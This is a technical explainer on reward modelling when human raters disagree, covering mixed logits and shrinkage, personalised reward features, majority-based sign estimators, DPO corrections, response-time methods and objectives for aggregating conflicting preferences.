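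The method needs a candidate coefficient vector close to that of each kind of rater, but a full grid of candidates is impossibly large in thousands of dimensions. With the 2,880 features that Aouad and colleagues used, a grid with only two values per feature would have about 10⁸⁶⁷ candidates. Random candidates do not help much, because the closest of a million random directions in that space would typically still be about 85 degrees from a given rater's coefficient vector.

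A grid becomes practical if raters differ in only a few learned directions, as in the low-rank model. The grid has to cover only raters' positions along those directions, and the rewards for every candidate position can be computed from the network's few outputs. Even the 100,000 candidates for five directions are manageable with 1,500 raters.

The problem is convex only while the network is fixed, so developers who train the outputs along with the shares face local optima again. Outputs learned from pooled comparisons may also miss the directions in which raters disagree. Developers could learn those directions from comparisons linked by rater, freeze the network and then estimate the shares on a grid. With enough comparisons per rater, the estimated shares could also show whether raters fall into a few clear groups or vary continuously, whereas a model with a fixed number of types assumes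 groups in advance.

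## Can each rater be given their own coefficients?

A developer who knows which rater produced each label can estimate separate coefficients for each rater, but a handful of labels provides little information about a person. A mixed logit supplements those labels with information about the other raters. Most reward models with personal weights skip this step and fit each rater's labels directly.

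Personal coefficients are useful when raters disagree. If Ines, Tom and Wei must all get the same answer about the painkillers, the short one is the better choice, and a random member of the group prefers it 54% of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can do better by choosing the answer after learning who is asking. If Ines and Tom get the short answer and Wei gets the cautious one, a random member of the group prefers the answer they get 86% of the time.

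### The population as a prior

Once an analyst has fitted a mixed logit, Bayes' rule turns it into estimates for individuals. The mixing distribution describes what the analyst believes about a rater before seeing any labels. If g is its density, the density of a rater's coefficients after T comparisons is proportional to

g(β) · σ(β·d₁) · … · σ(β·d_T),

where dₜ is again the chosen answer's features minus the rejected one's. To compute the mean of this distribution, the analyst can draw coefficients from the population and average them, giving each draw a weight equal to the probability of the rater's choices under it. With a finite number of rater types, the same calculation gives the type probabilities in the first step of EM.

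For a single, normally distributed coefficient with population mean b and variance τ², the result is approximately

ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · b, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here V is the sampling variance of the estimate from the rater's labels alone. The formula pulls each rater's estimate towards the population mean, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose the weight on brevity has mean −0.5 and variance 1 across raters, and every pair of answers differs by one unit of brevity. Two raters each pick the briefer answer three times out of four, but one has judged 4 pairs and the other 100.

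| Labels | Own estimate | V | ω | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The formula treats the likelihood as a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with only four labels. The exact posterior peaks at 0.25 for the first rater and at 1.02 for the second. If a rater picks the briefer answer all four times, the estimate without the prior is infinite, but the posterior peaks at 0.77.

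Shrinkage lowers the average error. When V is 1.33, the expected squared error is 1.33 for the rater's own estimate, 1 for the population mean and 0.57 for the combination. But the raters' own estimates are too spread out, and the shrunk ones are too close together. If V were 1.33 for everyone, their variances would be 2.33 and 0.43, compared with a true variance of 1. An analyst therefore can't recover the mixing distribution just by plotting individual estimates.

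### Shrinking how raters use a scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the shrinkage formula to scores from 0 to 100 that PRISM raters gave to answers. Some raters spread their scores widely and others bunch them together. The method takes a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons and fits a line for each rater,

score = a · reward + c + noise,

then shrinks the slope a and the offset c towards their population averages. To estimate τ² for the slopes, it takes the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracts the average V, which removes the excess spread from sampling noise. It does the same for the offsets.

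For 1,394 raters with 6 to 144 ratings each, the root-mean-square error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with shrinkage, which is 8.6% lower than with the common line. Shrinkage matters most for raters with few ratings. It beats the common line from five ratings onwards, whereas separate lines need 20 to match it. With about three ratings, shrinkage does worse than the common line. This could not happen on average with the correct variances, so the estimated variances are probably wrong. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%.

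These gains are mostly irrelevant to pairwise comparisons. Shrinking the offsets alone gave a 7.5% reduction, but a rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two answers. A positive slope also never changes which answer scores higher, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the correction. The slopes do change the predicted choice probabilities, and log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. For comparisons, PEBS therefore gives each rater their own preference strength, but Ines and Wei still rank answers in the same order.

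### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues let the rankings differ by replacing the reward model's single output with a short list of learned features φ and giving each rater h a weight vector w_h. The reward is φ(x, y) · w_h, and training minimises the usual reward-model loss over the features and all the weight vectors together. This model has the same structure as the low-rank mixture described earlier. The only addition to the data is a rater identifier. For a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only w_h by logistic regression, which has a concave log likelihood.

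The method doesn't estimate a mixing distribution, so nothing in the loss keeps a rater's weights close to other raters' weights. This is a problem when labels are scarce. With 32 features and ten labels, some weight vector will generally predict all ten labels correctly, and scaling that vector up always raises the likelihood, so the fitted weights depend on when the optimiser stops. A developer could instead estimate a normal mixing distribution from the training raters and add its log density to the new rater's log likelihood. The problem would stay concave, and its solution would be the peak of the new rater's posterior in a mixed logit.

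Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 60,829 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They simulated 120 raters who put different weights on these scores, then adapted the model to three new raters using 10 to 90 labels from each. When most training raters cared about one quality each, a pooled model predicted two of the new raters well, and adaptation added little. In a second population, where the raters' preferences came in opposite pairs, the pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while the model with personal weights did roughly as well as before.

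Refitting only the last layer of the pooled model for each new rater worked less well in that second population. This supports the earlier concern about features trained on pooled comparisons. Developers need rater identifiers both when they train the features and when they adapt the model to a new rater.

Personal weights also improved the choice of answers. In a test with simpler tastes, such as for length or alliteration, the adapted model and the pooled model each picked the answer it rated highest among 40 candidates. With 30 labels from a new rater, the adapted model's pick was better by that rater's standard in 66% of the cases that weren't ties. None of these tests used human raters. The most realistic one used eight existing reward models as raters and kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. Given enough labels, adaptation matched or beat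 the pooled model for each of the eight.

### Mixtures of prototypes

Two related methods restrict the personal weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models a rater's reward as a weighted average of a few shared "basis" rewards, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to one. Suppose there are two basis rewards, equal to Ines's and Wei's. The best approximation to Tom's coefficients of 2 on brevity and 1 on caution is then 1.6 and 0.8, which is fairly close. But no average of the two can represent someone who dislikes caution. The restriction keeps estimates from growing without limit, but it excludes any rater outside the range of the basis rewards.

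*PAL* (2024) places answers and raters in the same learned space, where an answer at f gets a higher reward the closer it is to the rater's ideal point u. Each ideal point is a weighted average of shared prototypes. The reward is −|f − u|². Expanding the square, as for the raters with an ideal length, leaves the shared features f and |f|², on which the rater's weights are 2u and −1. PAL is therefore also a model with shared features and personal weights, except that every rater has the same weight on |f|².

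Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to a full mixed logit than PAL and LoRe, which fit individual raters without a distribution over them. VPL uses amortised inference, as Rodrigues did. One network turns a rater's comparisons into a normal distribution over a hidden vector z, which has a standard normal prior. A second network computes the reward from the answer and z. Together, the prior and the second network define a mixing distribution over reward functions, which need not be linear in z.

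Bose and colleagues compared the three methods on raters who were not in the training data. For PRISM, they used 643 training raters and 643 new ones, with about four labels each. For Reddit summaries, they used 20 training raters and 20 new ones, with 50 labels per new rater. The table shows accuracy on the new raters' other comparisons.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 labels per training rater | Reddit, 150 labels per training rater |
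|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, because four binary labels leave a rater's weights very uncertain, and 50 labels gave a gain of only 2.4 to 6.2 points on Reddit. PRISM raters may differ from each other more than Reddit raters do, but LoRe's basis rewards may also suit the average rater better than the pooled reward does. Scoring the new raters with the training raters' average weights would show how much of the gain comes from the better basis rewards and how much from fitting each rater's weights.

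PAL did almost as well as LoRe for PRISM raters in its training data (70.8% against 71.0%), so its difficulty is adapting to new raters. VPL's accuracy barely rose when new raters supplied more labels. Both results come from a paper that proposes a competing method. When Barreto and colleagues imitated VPL's original test, reward features and VPL had nearly the same accuracy (61.6% and 61.5%), but that test included only raters from the training data.

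### Inferring a rater's coefficients in context

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, adapt to a new rater without fitting any parameters. They draw raters' coefficients from a population and train a transformer to predict a rater's next label from some of that rater's labelled comparisons. The transformer's parameters are the same for every rater, and the labels in its input supply the information about the individual. It can learn to use the training population as a prior, but it does not output an estimate of the mixing distribution.

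Sun and colleagues say that binary labels are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unseen raters, even with unlimited data and expressive transformers, but their proof covers only a single layer of "linear attention". This layer multiplies each feature difference by its label, +1 or −1, averages the products and applies a fixed matrix. With one feature, the matrix is a single multiplier, and if all differences are one unit, the average for a rater with coefficient θ is tanh(θ/2). A multiplier of 2.16 recovers θ = 1 but gives 2.09 for θ = 4, so the layer predicts an 89% win rate where the true rate is 98%.

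This error arises because one linear layer cannot invert a nonlinear function, as the theorem shows. The labels are sufficient to identify the coefficients if the feature differences vary in every direction. The average is then the gradient of a strictly convex function of the coefficients, so no two coefficient vectors produce the same average. A logistic regression on the same labels would converge to the correct coefficients.

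The remedy in the paper is to record how long raters take, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. In the standard drift-diffusion model of decisions, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ until it reaches one of two thresholds. With thresholds at ±½ and z the label, this gives

Δ = ½ · E[z] / E[response time],

which is linear in the coefficients. The theory estimates both averages from several raters with identical coefficients who judge the same pair, so it really describes a rater type and not an individual.

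In simulations, using response times raised the linear layer's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for raters unlike those in training, but lowered it from 93.6% to 87.8% for familiar ones. Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. For people held out of training as a new type, response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four example choices and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. Chatbot answers would be a harder test, because the time a rater takes also depends on how much there is to read.

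### How many labels does each rater need?

Sharing features across raters greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 1,500 raters and the 4,096 features that Bose and colleagues used, separate reward models would need about 6.1 million coefficients. A shared linear map from those features to five new ones needs 20,480 parameters, and five weights per rater add 7,500, for a total of 27,980. PRISM has about 42,000 comparisons, which could support the shared model but not the separate ones.

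Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, work out what this saves. Let N raters each supply n labels, and let a shared map reduce d features to k. The bound concerns how far a rater's personal policy falls short of the best policy for that rater. For a linear map, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most of order

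√(k²d/(Nn) + k²/n).

The first term is the error from learning the shared features, and it shrinks as more raters are added. The second is the error from learning one rater's weights, and only labels from that rater reduce it. The same bound holds for a new rater who supplies n labels after the features are fixed.

Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case shortfall below order √(k/n). Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many labels from the same person, however many other people have contributed. In the linear case, the two results differ by a factor of √k. A prior can still reduce the average shortfall below this worst case if raters are similar in most of the k directions, because shrinkage then removes most of the noise in those directions.

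The upper bound also assumes that the raters' weight vectors are spread roughly evenly over all k directions. If only ten of 1,500 raters care whether an answer suits a screen reader, the comparisons contain little information about that feature, and the shared map may leave it out. While the map stays frozen, the model then can't learn this preference for an eleventh such rater, however many labels they provide.

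### Do raters have stable coefficients?

All these methods assume that a rater's past labels reveal tastes that will still apply to the next prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this with two datasets in which the same people rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-duplicate prompts and answers where the same person had rated both, and in 136 pairs (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

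An appendix to the paper gives a PRISM rate of 55%, from 43,933 pairs. This larger set seems to match pairs on the prompt alone, although PRISM raters scored several models' answers to a prompt. Even a perfectly consistent rater would score a good answer and a bad one differently, so the 20% figure is the better guide.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

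A logit already allows for random noise in each choice, so it can easily accommodate some of this inconsistency. A rater who scores greetings at random has small coefficients for greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for people who weigh real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. But they object that a noise model cannot distinguish these people from those who have no preference at all, or from those who respond to wording that the reward model should ignore.

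They also asked whether inconsistency is specific to particular raters. For each rater and each theme of harm, they divided the variance of the ratings within the theme by the variance expected if that rater's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio below one means that the rater rated requests on the same theme more alike than expected by chance. Most raters' average ratios were below one. Across 2,216 combinations of 97 raters and the themes, a mixed-effects model attributed about 11% of the total variance to raters (0.008), 51% to themes (0.036) and 37% to the residual (0.026).

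Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Screening by the ratio itself would remove many of the more permissive opinions, because raters with above-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points lower.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of stability because it compares ratings of different requests. A theme that mixes mild and extreme requests will have a high ratio even if every rater's coefficients are constant. Some of the variance between themes may therefore reflect how Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests. There is also some evidence of stability over time. When Raj fitted each PRISM rater's line to earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for a random split. However, that result concerns how people use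 the scale, not which features they like.

If tastes vary by theme, the shrinkage formula needs another term. Suppose the weight on caution has a variance of 1 between raters and 0.5 between themes for the same rater. With unlimited labels on medical questions, a developer would know a rater's medical weight exactly, but the best ω for predicting their legal weight would still be 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, because medical labels provide no information about how the rater's legal tastes differ from their overall tastes. Twenty labels spread over ten themes can therefore predict a rater's weight on a new theme better than a hundred labels on one theme.

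## Can the average preference be estimated without fitting the mixture?

A developer who trains one model for everyone needs only the average utility of each answer, not each rater's coefficients or the mixing distribution. Anonymous comparisons are enough to rank answers by average utility if raters' tastes are symmetric around their mean. If tastes are skewed, the developer generally needs more information, such as several labels from the same rater, a label from every rater type, or the time each rater took to choose.

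### Majority choices and average utility

Aouad and colleagues build what they call the sign estimator on this symmetry. Let Δ̄ be the average utility of answer A minus that of answer B, and let e be the amount by which a rater's own utility difference deviates from Δ̄. Answer A's win rate is then

g(Δ̄) = E[σ(Δ̄ + e)].

Suppose e and −e are equally likely. When Δ̄ is zero, the choice probabilities of raters with opposite deviations average to one half because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so g(0) is one half. Since σ is increasing, g is too. Answer A therefore wins more than half its comparisons with B exactly when its average utility is higher than B's.

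This holds in cases where the pooled model fails. In the earlier counterexample, with raters split evenly between coefficients of (2, −1) and (0, 1), the pooled estimate wrongly rewarded the second feature. If two answers differ by x₁ and x₂ on the two features, the win rate is

½ · [σ(2x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂)],

which exceeds one half exactly when x₁ is positive. The majority ignores the second feature, as it should.

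Aouad and colleagues state their symmetry assumption for each answer separately, but their proof requires the differences in utility between answers to be symmetric. For example, suppose three equally common raters compare two answers with the same average utility. The raters' utilities deviate from that average by −1, 0 and 1 for the first answer and by 0, 1 and −1 for the second. Each list is symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2, so the first answer wins 47.3% of comparisons rather than 50%. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the whole coefficient vector is symmetric around its mean.

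If the assumption holds, majority preferences can't form a Condorcet cycle, because they follow average utility. A clear cycle in the win rates would therefore show that tastes are skewed.

### From majorities to a reward function

Most datasets have too few labels per pair to count a majority. Aouad and colleagues instead choose the reward function that predicts the most labels correctly, replacing the pooled model's log loss with a classification loss. The best prediction for any pair is the majority's choice. Under symmetry, average utility predicts that choice on every pair, so no reward function can do better. Any other reward function that does as well must order the sampled pairs in the same way. The pooled model is also fitted to the size of each win rate. A single reward function generally can't match all the win rates, and the resulting compromise can reverse the order of some pairs.

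SILO's *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity* (2026), the abstract of a seminar talk at the University of Wisconsin, describes the method as repurposing an existing estimator. The loss has the same form as the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1975.

The number of correct predictions changes in jumps, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Finding the exact optimum is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the jump with a sigmoid. If Δ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, this amounts to minimising

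−σ(κΔ) instead of −log σ(Δ).

κ starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.02 repeatedly until it reaches 15. The gradual increase matters because the curve is nearly flat away from zero when κ is large. At κ = 15, if the model gives the rejected response one more unit of reward than the chosen one, the label has about a millionth of the influence it would have if the two rewards were equal.

The change is easy to make in an existing pipeline and adds almost no computation. But the loss is no longer convex, even with linear rewards, so training can stop at a local optimum. The usual convex substitutes for classification loss don't help, since one of them is the logistic loss that the pooled model already uses.

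The estimator also needs more data than an ordinary logit. With linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimate and the mean coefficient vector shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times an ordinary logit needs.

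We can see where the cube root comes from by comparing the true direction with one at a small angle α to it. They predict different choices only for feature differences in a thin wedge, which contains a share of the raters' comparisons proportional to α. Inside the wedge, win rates differ from one half by an amount also proportional to α. The wrong direction therefore lowers expected accuracy by about α², while the sampling error in the estimated accuracy difference is about √(α/n). We can tell the two directions apart once α² exceeds √(α/n), that is, when α exceeds n^(−1/3).

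The exponent of one third in the bound doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas nonparametric estimates of the whole mixing distribution typically converge more slowly as that number grows. But the bound's constant does depend on it, partly through how densely the feature differences cover a small region around zero. With thousands of features, that coverage can be extremely thin, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate from 200,000 comparisons with 2,880 features.

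### A direction without a scale

The sign estimator recovers the direction of the mean coefficients but not their length, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change its predictions. The missing length matters little when rewards are linear, because the policy depends only on the reward divided by the KL penalty λ, and developers tune λ anyway.

With a more flexible reward function, the guarantee covers only the order of the answers. Average rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same order as 0, 1 and 10, but no choice of λ makes the resulting policies match. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The order is enough for a developer who always picks the highest-scoring answer, but generally not for one who trains a policy with a KL penalty.

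### The test on simulated personas

Aouad and colleagues compared the two estimators on the simulated personas described earlier. They chose half of the personas to represent clusters in the interview data and the rest at random. To get a persona's choice probability, they took the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to replying "1" or "2". They then increased the variance of the personas' tastes to see how this affected each estimator.

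| Variance of tastes, relative to the original | Angle from the mean, pooled | Angle from the mean, sign | Pairs ranked differently, pooled | Pairs ranked differently, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

With the original tastes, the sign estimator's ranking differed from the true average ranking on 29% fewer pairs. The paper also reports a reduction of about 40%, based on rougher figures. The personas' tastes were not made symmetric, so the reduction occurred despite whatever skew they had.

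It is less clear that the improvement came from handling disagreement better. Quadrupling the variance of tastes raised the pooled model's angle by less than three degrees, which suggests that the model would still be about 60 degrees off if all the personas had identical tastes. The gap between the two methods' angles also grows only from 22 degrees in the first row to 25 in the last. Much of the sign estimator's advantage may therefore come from how it handles limited data in 2,880 dimensions. Running both methods on identical raters would settle this, but Aouad and colleagues don't report such a test. Disagreement does seem to explain part of the gain in ranking, which doubles from 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points as tastes vary more.

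They also fitted rater types with the hard-assignment EM method of Chakraborty and colleagues and averaged the types' coefficients. Two types gave a better estimate than the pooled model, three and five types did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all without using rater identifiers. This is only weak evidence against mixtures, because in the setup the paper describes, each simulated rater made five comparisons, too few for hard assignment to sort raters reliably. The experiment also did not include soft assignment or a normal mixed logit.

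The personas were also all played by a single language model, and its 200 roles may understate real disagreement. Two randomly chosen personas differed by only about ten percentage points on average in their chance of preferring an answer. In the 2026 ICML version, Aouad and colleagues say that they tested the method on real human feedback too, where it predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of raters. But the classification loss directly rewards accurate predictions, so better accuracy on new labels doesn't show that the estimate is closer to average utility, which nobody can observe for real raters.

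### When tastes are skewed

The SILO abstract calls the method's assumption relatively mild. It is common in economics, but it excludes the most worrying case for the pooled model, in which a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. In the two-type example, the answer with negative average utility wins just over half its comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled model does.

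The sign estimator can do slightly worse than the pooled model. The mean coefficients of Ines, Tom and Wei put 1.25 times as much weight on caution as on brevity. When feature differences are normally distributed, this ratio is 0.86 for the pooled estimate and about 0.80 for the sign estimator. Wei cares intensely about caution, but Ines and Tom usually outvote Wei when caution conflicts with brevity.

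As the discussion of identification showed, comparing closer answers reduces the problem if utility is linear. A developer can check for the problem by refitting the sign estimator using only pairs with similar features. If tastes are symmetric, the estimated direction should stay the same apart from sampling error, so a clear change suggests that they are not. The check needs a lot of data because the labels on such pairs are nearly random.

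### Correcting DPO with two labels per rater

Shirali and colleagues don't assume symmetry. They correct DPO's predicted win rates for disagreement, using the variance V of raters' utility differences that they estimate from pairs of labels by the same rater. Let h be the reward difference implied by the policy, which is λ times the difference in log ratios that DPO uses. Expanding the logistic function around the average utility difference gives

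P(A beats B) ≈ σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V.

The expansion implies α = 1, while α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Training maximises the log likelihood with this expression in place of σ(h).

The short answer about painkillers has an average utility one third of a unit below that of the cautious answer, and V is 6.9. Ordinary DPO would predict from the true averages that the short answer wins 42% of the time, and the corrected formula predicts 56%. It actually wins 54% of the time, so the correction explains how an answer with lower average utility can win.

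Training has to infer reward differences from win rates, and the formula is less helpful in that direction. With V = 6.9 and α = 1, reward differences of −1.3, −0.25 and 1.7 all reproduce the 54% win rate. The second is close to the true value, but this pair's labels can't distinguish it from the others. If αV is below 4, only one difference fits, but it always has the same sign as the majority's preference. For a single pair, the correction therefore either gives the majority's preference or leaves the answer ambiguous. It may help more when a policy must fit comparisons among many answers at once.

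Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts and 40 answers arranged in a circle. Each of three rater types preferred answers near a different position: the prompt's position, ten places before it, or ten places after it. DPO favoured the middle position, although average reward was highest near the two outer positions. The corrected policy favoured the outer positions at α = 1 and came closer to the optimal policy as α increased. This may be because their method underestimates V when raters disagree strongly, and a larger α offsets the error. They did not test the correction on a language model.

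### Learning only from unanimous comparisons

If a developer can get a label from every rater type for each pair, Shirali and colleagues offer an exact solution. Suppose there are K equally common types, and type k's utility difference between A and B is Δ_k. The odds that type k picks A are exp(Δ_k), so the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are

exp(Δ₁) · exp(Δ₂) · … · exp(Δ_K) = exp(KΔ̄).

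Among unanimous votes, A therefore wins with probability σ(KΔ̄), which depends on the types only through their average. The developer drops every comparison with a split vote and trains ordinary DPO on the rest, with h multiplied by K.

Ines, Tom and Wei unanimously choose the short answer 1.2% of the time and the cautious one 3.1% of the time. The log of the ratio of these two rates is −1, and dividing it by the number of raters gives the average difference, −1/3. Using only the unanimous votes recovers the average exactly, but it discards 96% of the votes.

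The waste can be much worse. In the two-type example, a representative panel of seven majority members and three minority members would be unanimous in about one vote in 10,000, so each usable comparison would take about 100,000 labels. But almost all the unanimous votes would correctly reject the answer.

The panel must also contain the right mix of types. If the developer picks K raters at random for each vote, the odds of a unanimous vote for A are the pooled odds raised to the power K. A panel of three random raters would favour the short answer about painkillers. Developers therefore need to know raters' types, or find them by fitting a mixture, before they can use this method.

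The earlier experiment with Llama-3-8B used this loss and gained about four percentage points. For each pair, Shirali and colleagues drew new votes from the three simulated types until all three agreed. Real raters would tend to repeat their earlier answers, and the extra votes would cost money. Unanimous labels are also less noisy, which could improve training even if raters had identical tastes. If everyone values one answer a unit more than another, a single vote favours the better answer 73% of the time, compared with 95% for a unanimous vote of three. A fair test would give both methods the same total number of votes.

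A loss is consistent if, with unlimited data, it leads to the policy that is optimal for average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.2) that, with more than three rater types, any consistent loss that depends on the answers only through the policy and the reference policy must discard all split votes.

With one pair of answers, two types are enough to see why. Let their utility differences be h + s and h − s, so h is the average and s measures their disagreement. The probabilities of the four possible votes are in these proportions:

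| Vote | Both choose A | Only the first type chooses A | Only the second type chooses A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability | exp(2h) | exp(h + s) | exp(h − s) | 1 |

The optimal policy doesn't depend on s, so the expected slope of the loss at the correct policy must be zero for every s. Split votes contribute terms that grow and shrink with s, while the terms from unanimous votes don't involve s. These terms can cancel for every s only if the loss has zero slope on split votes, which would mean that split votes have no effect on the policy's training.

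The theorem covers only methods that train the policy directly with such a loss. Shirali and colleagues point out that a developer can instead fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average and run DPO. That uses all the data but requires fitting the mixture.

### Using response times

Developers who have only anonymous raters can collect more information with each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues argue for having raters choose among three answers. Developers can also record how long each choice took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses these times to estimate average utility without assuming symmetry or knowing which labels came from the same rater.

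They use the same drift-diffusion model as Sun and colleagues. In the two-type example with thresholds at ±½, a rater with a difference of −5 takes 0.10 units of time on average to choose, and one with a difference of 1 takes 0.23. The strength of the minority's preference therefore shows in its response times, though not in its votes.

The earlier formula for response times assumes identical tastes, and in this example it gives +0.07 instead of −0.8. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t such that, for a rater with any utility difference Δ,

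E[z · w(t)] = Δ,

where z is +1 if the rater picks A and −1 if the rater picks B. Since this holds for every rater, averaging z · w(t) over a mixed population gives the average utility difference, whatever the mixing distribution. In the two-type example, the expected value is −0.8.

With thresholds at ±½, a choice made in a quarter of an indifferent rater's average time gets a weight of 6.0. The weight falls to 2.0 at half the average time, 0.31 at the average time, and 0.01 at twice the average time.

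With linear utility, the developer computes z · w(t) for each label and regresses it on the feature differences by least squares. This takes little compute, has no local optima, and recovers the scale of the mean coefficients as well as their direction. The weights depend on the threshold, which Echenique and colleagues estimate mainly from the fastest responses. They prove that the whole procedure converges to the true mean if utilities are bounded, though the threshold estimate converges slowly.

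They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and ten dollars later. The target was the average of the coefficients fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled logit. These similarities correspond to angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so the pooled logit was already close to the target in this problem, which had only two features.

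The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If the raters who prefer short answers are also hastier, the method overstates how much they care about brevity. A rater who clicks quickly without reading gets very large weights, which adds noise even if the clicks are random. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for varying thresholds and for time spent on things other than deciding. For chatbot answers, reading is likely to take up the largest share of that time. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers would have to collect new data to try the method on a language model.

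## What should a single model maximise once raters are known to differ?

A fitted mixing distribution describes what raters want, but a developer training one model for all of them must still decide how to weigh their conflicting preferences. Even perfect knowledge of every rater would not determine those weights.

In the earlier painkiller example, a policy that gives the short answer with probability p, and the cautious answer otherwise, has an average reward of 2p for Ines, 1 + p for Tom and 4(1 − p) for Wei. Without a KL penalty, four objectives from recent research lead to four different policies.

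| Objective | What the policy should achieve | Chance of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | The highest mean reward across raters | 0% |
| Max-min | The highest reward for the worst-off rater | 67% |
| Nash learning | At least an even chance against any rival policy | 100% |
| Proportionality | Answers in proportion to raters' support | 54% |

### The case for average utility

A policy's average utility is a mean over raters and over answers, and the order of the two averages doesn't matter. Aouad and colleagues can therefore fine-tune using only each answer's mean reward across raters.

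The best-known argument for this objective comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility, that society's do too, and that society never goes against a unanimous preference. From these assumptions, he proved in 1955 that society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem suits language models because a policy is a gamble over answers. It does not determine the weights, so equal weights need a further argument. Harsanyi argued for them on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the highest average utility.

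Harsanyi's utilities, however, measure strength of preference by the gambles a person would accept, whereas a logit's utilities measure it by how consistently the person chooses. We therefore cannot infer from Wei's weight of 4 on caution what risks Wei would take to get a cautious answer.

### Protecting the worst-off rater

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. Their policy maximises

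min_k E[r_k(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_k is the reward function of rater type k. The rule is most attractive when a mild benefit to many people comes with a serious harm to a few. Suppose that 70% of raters gain 1 from an answer and 30% lose 2, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. Average utility favours the answer by 0.1, and max-min rejects it. But max-min would also reject an answer that 999 raters love and one mildly dislikes.

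It also fits badly with a normal mixing distribution, which has no worst-off rater. However good an answer is, some raters in the tail assign it an arbitrarily low utility if tastes for its features vary. Park and colleagues study a family of compromises,

(1/α) · log E[exp(α · r)],

where the expectation runs over raters. It tends to the average as α approaches zero and to the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. If an answer's reward is normal across raters with mean m and variance v, the expression equals m + αv/2, so α = −1 subtracts half the variance from the mean. An answer worth 2 to everyone scores 2 by this measure, while one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest scores 1.57.

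### Comparisons do not fix a zero point

Max-min compares levels of utility across people, but choices reveal only the differences between one person's utilities. If we add 4 to both of Wei's rewards, Wei chooses as before, yet the max-min policy now always gives the short answer. If we add 4 to Ines's and Tom's rewards instead, it always gives the cautious one. We can't determine which of these is right from comparison data, however much we collect.

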